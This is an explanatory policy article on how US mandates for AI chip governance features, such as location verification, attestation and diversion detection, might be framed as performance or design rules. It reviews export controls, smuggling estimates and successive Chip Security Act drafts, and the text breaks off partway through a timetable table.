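# Performance-based and design-prescriptive mandates for AI chip governance features

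## AI chips, export controls and the features governments want

A government can order companies that design advanced AI chips to build in governance features, which are functions in or around a chip that let someone check or limit its location, users or uses. The order can be a performance rule, which states the required result and lets the company choose the method, or a design rule, which specifies the method, down to a component or protocol. The US debate over such mandates took shape in 2025, mainly because of concern that chips were reaching China in breach of American export controls.

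### The chips and who designs them

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor specialised for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the H100, then the flagship chip of the American company Nvidia, cost about $34,000 when it was released in 2022. Chips of this class each draw around 1,000 watts at full load, and the largest AI projects use tens or hundreds of thousands of them, linked in data centres.

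Few companies design such chips. The five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei) had shipped roughly 20 million by late 2025, and Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and over 66% of the computing capacity. Google has made its chips mainly for its own data centres. A mandate on exported chips would therefore mainly affect Nvidia and, to a lesser extent, AMD. "Vendor" here means a company that designs and sells AI chips.

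The vendor often doesn't deal directly with the final user. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some customers buy from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and others from resellers, many small firms around the world that buy their stock from a few large distributors.

### Controls that turn on place and user

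The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs US export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. These controls have broadly covered advanced AI chips since October 2022. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on where the chip is going and who will use it.

Both tests have changed often. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) shifted some chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. One condition caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to US customers. In May, Quartz (2026) reported that BIS had reminded sellers that a company headquartered in China needs a licence even for chips it buys for a site elsewhere.

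On 19 November 2026, an interim final rule took effect immediately, with public comment to follow. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop restricted companies from renting abroad the computing power they may not import. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, sets out the terms. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, with an exception for certain US-related parties. So do shipments to any data centre, anywhere, that the exporter knows will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Total processing performance is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit width of the numbers it handles.

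The data-centre control can also apply long after the export. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation if the operator starts renting them to a restricted customer. The use of a chip can therefore become unlawful without the chip being moved, and a feature that reported only location would not detect the change.

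### Why the controls weaken after the sale

After an exporter ships a chip, the buyer can resell it, move it or build it into a larger cluster. American law still applies to the chip abroad, so a foreign reseller who breaks the rules is liable. But Avellar and Grunewald explain that to prove a violation, investigators need company records and perhaps inspections abroad, which may be impractical without the foreign government's help. Diversion is the movement of a chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow. A vendor is liable for diversion by a reseller only if the vendor had "knowledge" of the plan. Under BIS guidance, however, a seller must look into "red flags" and may not deliberately remain ignorant.

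BIS also has no current record of where the chips are. Its licence applications and export filings show past exports but not which chips are in a given building today, and its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. One programme, for pre-approved foreign data centres, required its members to keep such logs and report twice a year, but the November rule abolished it.

BIS is also short of money. The administration has requested $450 million for it in fiscal year 2027, but that has to cover far more than chips, and Avellar and Grunewald judge that even the full amount would not close the gap.

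The most detailed public estimate of AI chip smuggling into China is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It puts the computing power smuggled in through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so a newer chip counts for more than one. The central estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

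Epoch AI estimated the diversion of AI chips to China in two ways. On the export side, its researchers added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounted them for error, and scaled up the total to account for undiscovered cases. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of grey-market sellers by the likely volume of each. The scaling is the weakest step because the share of diversion that comes to light is uncertain. The central assumption is about a quarter, but the model allows for anything from a tenth to well over half, and the available evidence is not enough to determine the true figure. Many of the underlying allegations have also yet to be proven in court.

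An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, is lower, with a median of around 140,000 chips for 2024 alone and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The two studies are not independent, because Epoch AI reused much of the CNAS method for the resale side. Customs data offer a rough separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

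The volume of AI chip smuggling is very uncertain, but smuggling almost certainly occurs. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* presents a good deal of evidence against the 2025 claim by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". According to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), US authorities have since said that they have charged seventeen defendants across six smuggling investigations.

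The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, illustrates how slowly the present tools work. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and visited the company with Singaporean officials a month later. In November 2026 the government published this timeline and announced no charges. The public still does not know whether the other 50,000 or so processors are in China, in a warehouse or in a building that Nvidia did not count.

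### The features under discussion

Chips that could provide evidence about themselves would shorten such an inquiry. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers most of the candidate features. The paper grew out of a 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers.

- Location verification gives a verifier (whoever checks the evidence) grounds for believing that a chip is, or is not, in a certain area.
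- Usage metering records how much computation a chip has done, so that an auditor can test a company's account of what it trained.
- An expiring licence lets the chip work only while it holds a valid signed permission, which the issuer can decline to renew.
- A limit on chip-to-chip links caps the number of chips that can exchange data at high speed, and so the size of the model that a group of them can practicably train.
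- Tamper evidence makes it visible that someone has opened or altered the device.

Location verification and metering only provide information about a chip. An expiring licence can stop a chip from working, and a link limit can keep it out of a large cluster, so both are far more contentious abroad. After Chinese authorities questioned the security of its products in 2025, Nvidia published a statement that its chips contain no "kill switches". Location verification does not need a kill switch, as Transformer notes, and American politicians have taken it up. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exploring location verification, and the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require it for exported chips. Tamper evidence supports the other features, because a chip's owner has physical access to it and plenty of time to attack it.

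### How a chip proves which chip it is

A remote check must first establish which chip is responding. It can do so through attestation, in which the chip proves its identity by signing a statement with a key held inside it. A printed serial number is inadequate because a smuggler can move the label to another device.

The vendor gives each chip its own secret number, the private key, and designs the hardware so that the key should never leave the chip. Each private key has a matching public key, which anyone may see. The chip signs messages with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Deriving the private key from the public key would take an infeasible amount of computation.

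A check goes like this. The verifier picks a fresh random number *n*, the challenge, and sends it to the chip. The chip takes *n* together with *m*, a short digital fingerprint of its firmware (the low-level software that operates it), computes a signature

*s* = Sign(private key, *n*, *m*)

and sends back *m* and *s*. The verifier then computes Verify(public key, *n*, *m*, *s*), which comes out true only if the holder of the private key signed exactly those values. The challenge has to be new each time. Otherwise a smuggler could record one good reply and play it back for years after the chip had gone. The fingerprint matters because a genuine chip with altered firmware might lie about everything else.

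The verifier still needs a reason to believe that the public key belongs to a real AI chip and not to a program on a laptop. The vendor provides one by issuing a certificate, a signed statement that ties the public key to a particular device. Certificates are usually linked in a chain, in which the vendor's most closely guarded key, the root, signs a certificate for an intermediate key, and the intermediate key signs the chip's certificate. The verifier follows the signatures back to the root, whose public key it obtained beforehand. A verifier can check millions of chips this way if it trusts the root. The check is of little use to a verifier that doesn't, such as a foreign government that suspects an American vendor of issuing false certificates.

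Attestation alone does not show where a chip is. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), told Transformer that modern AI chips already support attestation, and that timing the signed reply would put a limit on how far away the chip can be. A chip still cannot reply while packed in a crate, so diversion in transit can be detected only later, when the chip fails to respond. And if someone extracts the chip's private key, another machine can reply in its place.

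### Who a mandate involves, and what they want

Congress writes the mandate, and the bipartisan sponsors of the Chip Security Act want chips to stay where their export licences allow. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to turn the statute into workable rules and enforce them. Its resources are limited, so it needs checks that do not require an inspector at every site.

The vendor has to build the feature and then sell the chip that contains it. Nvidia fears that overseas customers will distrust a chip that the US government can query, and will buy elsewhere. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, two industry bodies, wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee opposing "burdensome" tracking requirements and asking for a review of technical feasibility and standardisation before any law. Vendors could also benefit from these features. IAPS's *Location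 Verification for AI Chips* argues that better tools against diversion would reduce the need for bans or licence requirements on whole countries. The five countries in the November rule show that such country-wide restrictions are a real alternative.

An exporter, which may be the vendor, a server builder or a distributor, mostly wants to know when it has done enough to comply. The law firm Katten explains in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that, under the November rule, an exporter is presumed to know of a prohibited use if its data-centre customer withholds information about its own clients. Evidence from the chip could help with the part of that burden that concerns location. The chip owner wants its machines to keep running and its work to stay private. However, O'Gara and colleagues see a benefit for honest owners, who could cheaply show that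 they still have their chips.

The remaining party is the verifier, who wants evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the company under inspection. The verifier could be BIS, the exporter, an independent auditor or, under a future AI treaty, another state. The United States does not yet have a scheme for accrediting such auditors. The roles also overlap. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is developing location verification that relies on its own servers, which would make Nvidia the vendor, often the exporter, and the source of evidence about its own sales.

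Suppose Congress wants BIS to be able to tell whether a chip licensed for Malaysia is still there. A performance-based mandate would require vendors to make that possible, to a stated degree of reliability, and let Nvidia and AMD each choose how. A design-prescriptive mandate would require every exported chip to answer a signed and timed challenge, in a fixed format, from servers that BIS approves. Vendors know their hardware better than legislators do, which is a reason to let them choose the method. But the verifier has to work with whatever they choose, which is a reason to specify it.

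## Performance rules, design rules and the forms in between

The choice between the two mandates for Malaysia's chips is an old one in regulation. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004), an account of a workshop of American regulators and academics, distinguishes performance standards, which specify the outcome, from design (or technology-based) standards, which specify how to reach it.

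The workshop's participants pointed out that one can judge a rule's flexibility only against its ultimate goal. A rule that aircraft engines must have enough power to climb quickly leaves the maker free to choose the engine. But if the goal is to prevent crashes, the same rule is restrictive, because it prescribes a fast climb as one way to prevent them. For chips the goal is to prevent diversion, so a rule about location already prescribes part of the method, even if it leaves open how to locate the chip.

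Performance rules also vary. Coglianese and colleagues contrast a rule that plants beside a railway must not "become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility" with a rule that they must stay at least three feet from the track. Both state results, but an inspector can check the three-foot rule with a tape measure, while the looser rule calls for judgement. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese 2017) lists other differences, including how close the required outcome is to the regulator's real goal and who has to prove compliance. The burden of proof matters a good deal for chips, because a rule that requires Nvidia to show that its chips are in place is much stricter than one that requires BIS to show that they are not.

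### One requirement at five levels

According to Coglianese and colleagues, pure performance rules and pure design rules are the ends of a spectrum, and in practice regulators pick a point along it. A requirement aimed at chip diversion could sit at any of five points. The fourth involves delay-based location verification, which times a chip's signed reply to a landmark (a trusted server at a known place) to calculate the maximum distance between them.

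| Level | The rule | What the vendor may still choose | What the regulator must be able to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent the diversion of exported chips | Everything, including customers, contracts and chip features | How many chips have gone astray |
| 2 | Make diversion reliably detectable | The kind of evidence: location, tamper marks, usage records, site visits | How many diverted chips pass the check, and how many others fail it |
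| 3 | Show each chip's location within a stated distance, at a stated confidence | The method of finding the location | The error in trials with chips at known places |
| 4 | Use delay-based location verification | The protocol, the storage of the key, the landmarks | Whether the function is present and working |
| 5 | Run a named protocol with a key in a named hardware module | Suppliers, manufacturing and little else | Whether the chip matches the specification |

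A flat ban on diversion would express Congress's goal, but BIS could hardly enforce it, because nobody knows how many chips smugglers have diverted. Epoch AI's high estimate for China is more than five times its low one. One version of the rule would charge the vendor for each diverted chip. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* classes a pollution tax as a performance standard because the end state triggers the payment, and the same reasoning covers a charge on diversion. But the vendor would pay only for discovered cases. To deter as well as a charge on every diverted chip, the charge would have to equal the harm divided by the share of cases discovered. If a quarter are discovered, which is Epoch AI's central assumption, the charge would be four times the harm. Epoch AI's range for that share runs from a tenth to well over half, so the multiplier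 could be anywhere from ten to less than two.

A requirement to make diversion detectable changes the vendor's duty from stopping smugglers to producing evidence. To define "reliably", the rule needs two limits, one on missed diversions (diverted chips that pass the check) and one on false alarms (flags on chips that are where they should be). If the rule limited only missed diversions, a vendor could satisfy it with a check that flagged every chip. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) calls this type of mistake tunnel vision. For example, American regulators once required medicine containers that children could not open. Adults struggled with them too, and many left the bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Years passed before regulators required containers that resisted children but that adults could open.

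At level 3 the rule becomes precise enough to write as a formula. If *x* is the chip's true position, *y* the position that the method reports, *D* the permitted error and *p* the required confidence, the rule is

Pr(distance from *x* to *y* ≤ *D*) ≥ *p*

With *D* at 100 km and *p* at 95%, at least 95 of every 100 reported locations must fall within 100 km of the chip. BIS could test this by placing chips at known sites, so it is much easier to measure than diversion. But it is also further from the goal, because a chip passes if it stays in its Malaysian data centre while the operator rents it to a restricted Chinese company. A chip whose owner feeds it false signals may also pass, unless the trials include someone who tries to cheat. The Regulatory Review cites Volkswagen as a warning, because the company evaded an American performance standard for nitrogen oxide emissions for seven years.

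A rule that names the method has no accuracy figure unless its drafters add one. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within *t* milliseconds is at most 150 × *t* km away. A reply in 20 milliseconds places the chip within 3,000 km of the landmark. A circle of that radius around Singapore includes all of Malaysia and the Chinese city of Shenzhen, so a vendor could comply in full and BIS still could not tell whether the chip was in Malaysia or Shenzhen. Several workshop participants described prescriptive rules as sometimes a "fig leaf" over this sort of uncertainty, because the prescribed method's performance may be unknown or unexamined.

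A rule that requires a named protocol and a key stored in a named module is the simplest to inspect. A laboratory checks whether the chip matches the specification, and the same verification software can work on every vendor's chips. But BIS must satisfy itself before it writes the rule that the protocol gives the accuracy it wants and that the module keeps its key secret, because later inspections check only whether chips conform to the specification.

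### Rules that require a plan

Coglianese (2019), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, sorts rules by whether they require an end or a means, and by whether the requirement is broad or narrow. Levels 1 to 3 require ends, from broad to narrow, and levels 4 and 5 require narrow means. The remaining type, a rule that requires broad means, amounts to an order to manage the problem well. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, call this management-based regulation.

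They divide a company's work into planning, acting and output. A management-based rule applies to the planning, a design rule to the acting and a performance rule to the output. One of their examples is the set of food safety rules that the US Department of Agriculture issued in 1996. Meat and poultry plants must list the hazards at every stage of processing, identify the points where they can control them, set a limit for each point and keep records. Each plant chooses its own limits and methods.

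Under a similar rule, a chip vendor would have to identify the routes by which its chips could reach smugglers, choose a control for each route, such as a check on a reseller or a monthly query to the installed chip, and investigate failures. The regulator would also have to decide whether the vendor must follow its own plan. Massachusetts, for instance, requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to carry out the plans.

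Coglianese and Lazer also say that performance rules are likely to work where the government can measure the output cheaply. Design rules are likely to work where firms in an industry operate alike and use stable technology, since one method then fits everyone. Where neither condition holds, they see a strong theoretical case for management-based rules.

AI chips are a mixed case under this scheme. Diversion is hard to measure, but a chip's location under test conditions is not. There are few vendors, which makes them easier to study, but their products change with every generation. On these criteria alone, a performance rule on location looks better than a design rule. A management-based rule could then cover diversion that location does not reveal, such as when a data-centre customer conceals who its own clients are. But a vendor has little reason to carry out a costly plan properly if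 the regulator can't tell a serious plan from one that exists only on paper.

### Safe harbours, interfaces, bans and exporter rules

A safe harbour is a named method whose use counts as compliance with a performance rule without further proof. Suppose the rule requires location to within 100 km at 95% confidence, and BIS publishes a delay-based protocol that it accepts as sufficient. A vendor may use that protocol, or another method if it can show that the method meets the target.

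An equivalency clause, which Coglianese and colleagues describe, has nearly the same effect as the safe harbour but begins with a design rule. The rule prescribes the protocol and exempts any vendor that achieves comparable performance by other means. The inventor of a new method must therefore prove that it matches the protocol's performance, which may never have been measured, whereas under the safe harbour the inventor must prove that it meets the published figure of 100 km.

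Either arrangement can become a design rule. Some small firms would rather have clear instructions than pay to search for a method, and non-binding codes of practice provide those instructions. But Coglianese and colleagues warn that such codes sometimes turn into the prescriptive standards that performance rules were supposed to replace. Chip vendors are large enough to do their own research, but a vendor that faces a heavy penalty for a wrong guess may still prefer the method that BIS has approved.

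An interface standard governs how evidence is formatted and exchanged but leaves open the mechanism that produces it. It might require every chip to return its identity, the time, its location and an error margin in one signed format, whether the location came from timed replies or from a satellite receiver. This is a design rule for the message. A false location can also fit the format, so an interface standard needs another rule to ensure that the message is true. BIS might not have to write the format itself. In 1993, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) adopted a policy that agencies should rely on voluntary standards whenever feasible.

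A negative design rule, such as a ban on any function that lets an outsider switch a chip off, forbids one design and permits all others. It resembles a performance rule in leaving the vendor nearly all its freedom, but it secures no governance result, because a chip with no governance feature would comply. A ban on an outcome is a performance rule despite its negative wording. An example is "No location check may interrupt the owner's work for more than a second."

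Rules can also place the duty on the exporter rather than set requirements for the product, and these too can be performance or design rules. "An exporter must know where its chips are" is a performance rule, while "an exporter must obtain a signed reply from every chip each month" is a design rule. An exporter such as Dell can't redesign an Nvidia processor, so a duty on Dell affects Nvidia's designs only through what Dell is willing to buy. A product rule applies to the chip no matter who exports it, but it doesn't require anyone to query the chip after the sale.

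### Hard cases

If the permitted error is so small that only one known method can meet it, the rule is still a performance rule in form. The Regulatory Review quotes OMB's view that it is "misleading and inappropriate" to call a standard a performance standard if there is only one feasible way to meet it. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, had observed in 1982 that regulators sometimes write performance specifications that only a machine of a certain design can satisfy.

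OMB is right about the vendor's present freedom, but the rule differs from an ordinary design rule in two ways. The regulator checks the result, so a vendor fails if it applies the method badly. If someone invents another method that is equally accurate, vendors can use it without waiting for an amendment. Until then, the rule works as a design rule, and anyone who defends it as flexible should be able to say what the other method might be.

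A target can also be too loose to have any effect. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so if a rule permitted an error of 20,000 km, the vendor could comply without doing anything.

The compliance test can remove the freedom that the rule grants. If BIS accepts only the results of timed challenges from its own landmarks, a chip that finds its position by satellite fails, however accurate it is. Coglianese and colleagues describe the same problem at nuclear power plants, where a broad safety target may come with a strict modelling procedure, and the regulator may even have to approve the company's computer simulation.

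A requirement that the signing key must never leave the chip is harder to classify. It states a result and lets the vendor choose the circuit that achieves it, but keeping a key inside the chip is only one way to make evidence hard to forge. The workshop's participants gave a similar example, a rule on how well a pump in an industrial process must perform. They counted it as a performance standard, though one that may leave the company little discretion. It helps to ask who could do something different and still comply. An engineer could choose where on the chip to store the key, but a vendor that wanted to prove location without any key on the chip would not comply.

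### The legal preference for performance rules

American policy leans towards performance rules. *Executive Order 12866* (1993) requires agencies, "to the extent feasible", to "specify performance objectives" rather than the manner of compliance. President Obama repeated the instruction in 2011.

The 1993 order remains in use. OMB's *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review* shows a proposed rule that arrived for review on 20 August 2026. Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* lists three later orders by Presidents Biden and Trump that amended the 1993 order. None changed the clause on performance objectives. Ballotpedia's *Presidential Executive Order 12866 (Bill Clinton, 1993)* explains that a February 2025 amendment ended the exceptions for most independent agencies. This did not affect BIS, which is part of the Commerce Department and never had such an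 exception.

A BIS rule on chip features would probably fall under the order. The order exempts rules on military and foreign affairs functions, but not rules on the export of "non-defense articles", a term that ordinarily includes commercial chips under Commerce Department control. BIS could still justify a design rule by finding that a performance rule is infeasible because it has no way to measure the result. It could also cite the order's instruction to consider consistency and the costs of enforcement, since requiring a single method for all chips may be more consistent and cost less to enforce. The order does not bind Congress, so if a statute names a method, BIS has to apply it.

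The preference rests more on theory than on evidence. Coglianese and colleagues searched the academic literature and asked the workshop's participants and an international mailing list, but found no systematic study comparing the effects of performance standards with those of other approaches. In 2017, Coglianese wrote that the reasons for using performance-based regulation "remain largely theoretical and conjectural".

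Article 2.8 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, similarly requires governments to base technical regulations on performance "rather than design or descriptive characteristics", but only "wherever appropriate". That qualification leaves room for design rules, and the agreement also recognises national security as a legitimate aim of technical regulations.

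It is doubtful how far Article 2.8 applies to an American rule that covers only exports, because the agreement mainly governs how a country treats imported products. It would more clearly cover a Chinese ban on imported chips with a location function. Enforcement is weak in both cases. The WTO's Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, after the United States blocked new appointments, and since then a losing government has been able to stall a ruling by filing an appeal that the body cannot hear.

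## What the Chip Security Act texts ask for

BIS must apply any method that Congress names, so vendors' freedom depends first on the wording of the statute. The most advanced proposal is the Chip Security Act. Its sponsors have rewritten it several times, changing the central requirement from a location feature on every exported chip to a reliable way of detecting diversion.

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the first text, the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), on 8 May 2025. A week later Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House's *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and six others. A heavily revised version, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), followed in July. In August Huizenga adapted it as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a proposed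 addition to the annual defence bill.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another version on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Its wording here is as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). In June, Huizenga proposed a further revision for the next defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. Congress, 2026). The table places each text on the five-level scale, from level 1, the broadest result, to level 5, a named protocol in a named hardware module.

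| Text | What exported chips would need | Methods named | Deadline | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Mechanisms that "implement location verification" | None | 180 days | 3, without figures |
| July 2025 | The same | Audits, company certifications, pings, others | One year | 3, with a list of methods |
| August 2025 | A mechanism that "permits location verification" | The same | One year | 3, with a list of methods |
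| March 2026 | A mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of illegal diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable" | About four, including audits and pings | One year | 2, without figures |
| June 2026 | The same, but "to the extent consistent with" the Commerce Secretary's own recommendations | Audits, company attestations, pings, others | One year | 2, without figures |

Every version orders the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes BIS, to impose a requirement on exported chips. Most of a vendor's duties would therefore come from a later regulation.

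### From location to diversion

The May 2025 bill would have given the Secretary 180 days to require that chips be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before export. This is a level 3 requirement without figures for the permitted error or the confidence. A check that could not distinguish Malaysia from Shenzhen would arguably still have counted as location verification. BIS could have supplied the figures, but the bill did not require it to, and 180 days is a short time to measure what a method can achieve.

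The word "outfitted" made this a rule about the product. A summary on Capitol Releases, a site for congressional press releases, gives the same impression of the original bill. It says high-end chips "must have the ability to identify their location" before export.

In a second stage, the May bill required the Secretary to study further mechanisms within a year. These included "workload verification", which checks what a chip is computing, and ways to alter the functions of illicitly acquired chips. The Secretary then had to require any mechanisms he judged appropriate. A bill about location could thus have led to usage monitoring and remote disabling without another vote in Congress. By August the drafters had removed both items from the study list.

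Every text has kept the condition that the techniques be "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. The Secretary therefore could not set a target that nobody can yet meet in the hope that vendors will invent something. The first rule, due up to a year later, would also rest on what was possible when the act became law.

The July draft changed "outfitted with" to "secured by" and gave examples of what could count as a chip security mechanism:

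- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic certifications by a US-headquartered company, or its subsidiary, that all its chips are accounted for, if the Secretary is satisfied that the company keeps continuous and secure control of them;
- "ping-based location verification" through a trusted landmark server, which is delay-based location verification under another name;
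- any other mechanism that the Secretary determines can verify location "with significant confidence".

Audits and company certifications don't require any function in the chip. For example, an inspector can count the machines in a Malaysian data centre and compare them with the sales records. From July 2025 onwards, the sale of a chip with no governance feature could therefore still be lawful if the Secretary accepted audits for that buyer. "Significant confidence" is an incomplete performance test because it sets no numerical threshold, so 90% and 99.9% could both qualify.

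The committee's text of March 2026 and the June 2026 amendment went further by removing location from the central requirement. The chip must have a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether anyone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern". The amendment still lists pings among the possible mechanisms, but it also allows other kinds of evidence, which makes this a level 2 rule. Unlisted mechanisms must now demonstrate with significant confidence that the chip has not been illegally diverted, whereas the July draft required them to verify its location.

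The new wording is closer to Congress's goal, but in one respect it covers less. A "destination of concern" is a country under a US arms embargo, or another country that the Secretary names. If a reseller moved chips from Kuala Lumpur to Bangkok without permission, the May bill would have required a licence holder with credible information about the move to report it. Under the June text, no mechanism has to detect the move unless the Secretary has named Thailand. Mechanisms also don't have to detect a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia. The amendment directs the Secretary to study chips that someone has illegally "diverted or accessed", but the mechanism requirement mentions only diversion.

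A level 2 rule needs limits on missed diversions and false alarms, and the June text has neither. It also sets no limit on how long a diversion may go unnoticed, so the Secretary could call either yearly audits or a weekly ping reliable. With yearly audits, a chip diverted the day after a visit may be gone for twelve months before anyone knows. A weekly ping would reveal within about a week that the chip had stopped responding.

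The committee's March text required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", which a strict regulator could have used to insist on the best available method. The June text requires it to the extent consistent with the Secretary's recommendations to Congress, so modest measures satisfy the act if those are what the Secretary recommends.

### Whether a listed method is enough

Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, reads the committee's list as a set of alternatives, any one of which counts, with the Commerce Department deciding which. The department does decide, but the list is probably not a safe harbour, meaning that using a listed method wouldn't by itself prove compliance. The list appears in the definition of "chip security mechanism", and the requirement is for a mechanism that "enables reliable verification". An audit always meets that definition, but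 an audit so lax that smugglers could easily deceive it would not enable reliable verification.

The list favours the methods it names. Audits, company attestations and pings fall within the definition without evidence of how well they work, although an attesting company must satisfy the Secretary that it controls its chips securely. The inventor of any other method must persuade the Secretary that the method can "verifiably demonstrate with significant confidence" that a chip has not been diverted. This resembles an equivalency clause and has the same drawback for newcomers.

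The company attestations on the list are a company's own statements about its chips, not cryptographic attestations. The June text extends this route from American companies to any entity that the Secretary considers reliable. It also adds repair and disposal to the things that an American company must control. This closes a real gap, because broken chips could otherwise be diverted when they leave a well-guarded building.

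Rehman mainly criticizes the word "periodic". She argues that inspections work best at random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can rearrange the site before the auditors arrive. The text permits a predictable annual visit, but the Secretary could require surprise visits by regulation, and would have good reason to, since operators have deceived site auditors before.

### Limits on the design

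The June amendment is often described as banning certain designs, such as a kill switch. What it contains are "rules of construction", which tell a reader how not to interpret the act. Nothing in it may be construed to *direct* the Secretary to do any of the following:

- require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that meaningfully undermines its cybersecurity;
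- mandate a location verification mechanism that "requires physical changes to hardware";
- apply the requirements to a company that only manufactures chips to others' designs;
- require mechanisms for chips that are not designed or marketed for AI data centres;
- apply the act to chips inside the United States.

Geofencing here means making a chip stop or slow down outside a permitted area. The amendment leaves vendors free to add geofencing and does not forbid BIS to require it, so it is not a true negative design rule. The Secretary cannot cite this act as an instruction to require geofencing, but a clause telling the Secretary not to require it would have been much stronger. The amendment also leaves the Secretary's other export-control powers unchanged. Nvidia's foreign customers, whose fear of kill switches is one reason for the clause's political appeal, would get less reassurance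 from it than from a ban.

The hardware limit changed between drafts in a way that favours delay-based verification. The July 2025 text referred to a "hardware-based" location mechanism. A timed ping relies on a secret key inside the chip, so a vendor could have argued that pings were hardware-based and therefore excluded. The June 2026 wording refers only to mechanisms that require physical changes to hardware. If a chip already holds a suitable key, a firmware or software update can add the rest of the mechanism, and the limit doesn't apply.

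For chips that lack a well-protected key, the limit on redesign conflicts with the demand for reliability. A redesigned chip might be the most direct remedy, but the act would not direct the Secretary to require one for location verification. BIS would have to rely on audits or company attestations for those chips, or accept weaker evidence. A requirement for better tamper protection might fall outside the limit, because tamper protection is not itself a location mechanism, though a vendor would surely contest that reading.

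### What happens when a check fails

The May 2025 bill required the holder of an export licence to report "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. An exporter that doesn't know what happened to a chip can therefore comply without reporting anything. If a chip in Malaysia stops responding, for example, the exporter may have no credible information that any of these things occurred.

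The June amendment would instead require a report whenever a mechanism fails "to confirm that any covered integrated circuit product has not been illegally diverted". A missing confirmation would itself be reportable, which shifts the burden of proof from BIS to the companies. The amendment allows a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism, which matters because machines lose power and networks fail for innocent reasons. The clause's value would depend largely on the length of this grace period. A week would give a smuggler little time, but six months would be enough to ship the chips and install them elsewhere.

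However, the June text says only that the final rule "may include" this reporting requirement. Earlier versions were firmer. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), a summary from an advocacy group that supports the bill, described the March version as directing the Commerce Department to make reporting of credible information mandatory. The June drafters seem to have removed that duty but left a reference to it. The amendment still directs the Secretary to consult the public on procedures for submitting "such notifications", although no earlier clause in the requirement mentions notifications.

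The same passage calls for public comment on which "categories of persons" the requirement should cover, so the amendment does not settle whether the vendor, the server builder, the exporter or the data-centre owner would have to secure the chip. Under the May bill, the mechanism had to be on the chip before export, so the vendor would naturally have done the work. An audit, by contrast, takes place at the buyer's site, years after the vendor has been paid.

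Chips already abroad mostly fall outside the requirement, because it applies only when a company exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The 50,000 or so processors missing from Nvidia's count at Megaspeed's sites would become subject to it only if someone lawfully moved them again, and smugglers do not move chips lawfully. A separate clause would help more with such cases. It allows but does not require the Secretary to verify the ownership and location of any exported covered chip, to keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and to demand the necessary information from anyone involved in its design, sale or distribution. BIS has no such record today.

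### How a result could become a method within a year

The June amendment states a result, yet several of its clauses steer the Secretary towards naming a method. It sets this timetable, with the dates that would follow if the president signed the act on 31 December 2026:

| Deadline after enactment | What the Secretary must do | Example date |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | Begin assessing possible mechanisms and their costs | 31 December 2026 |
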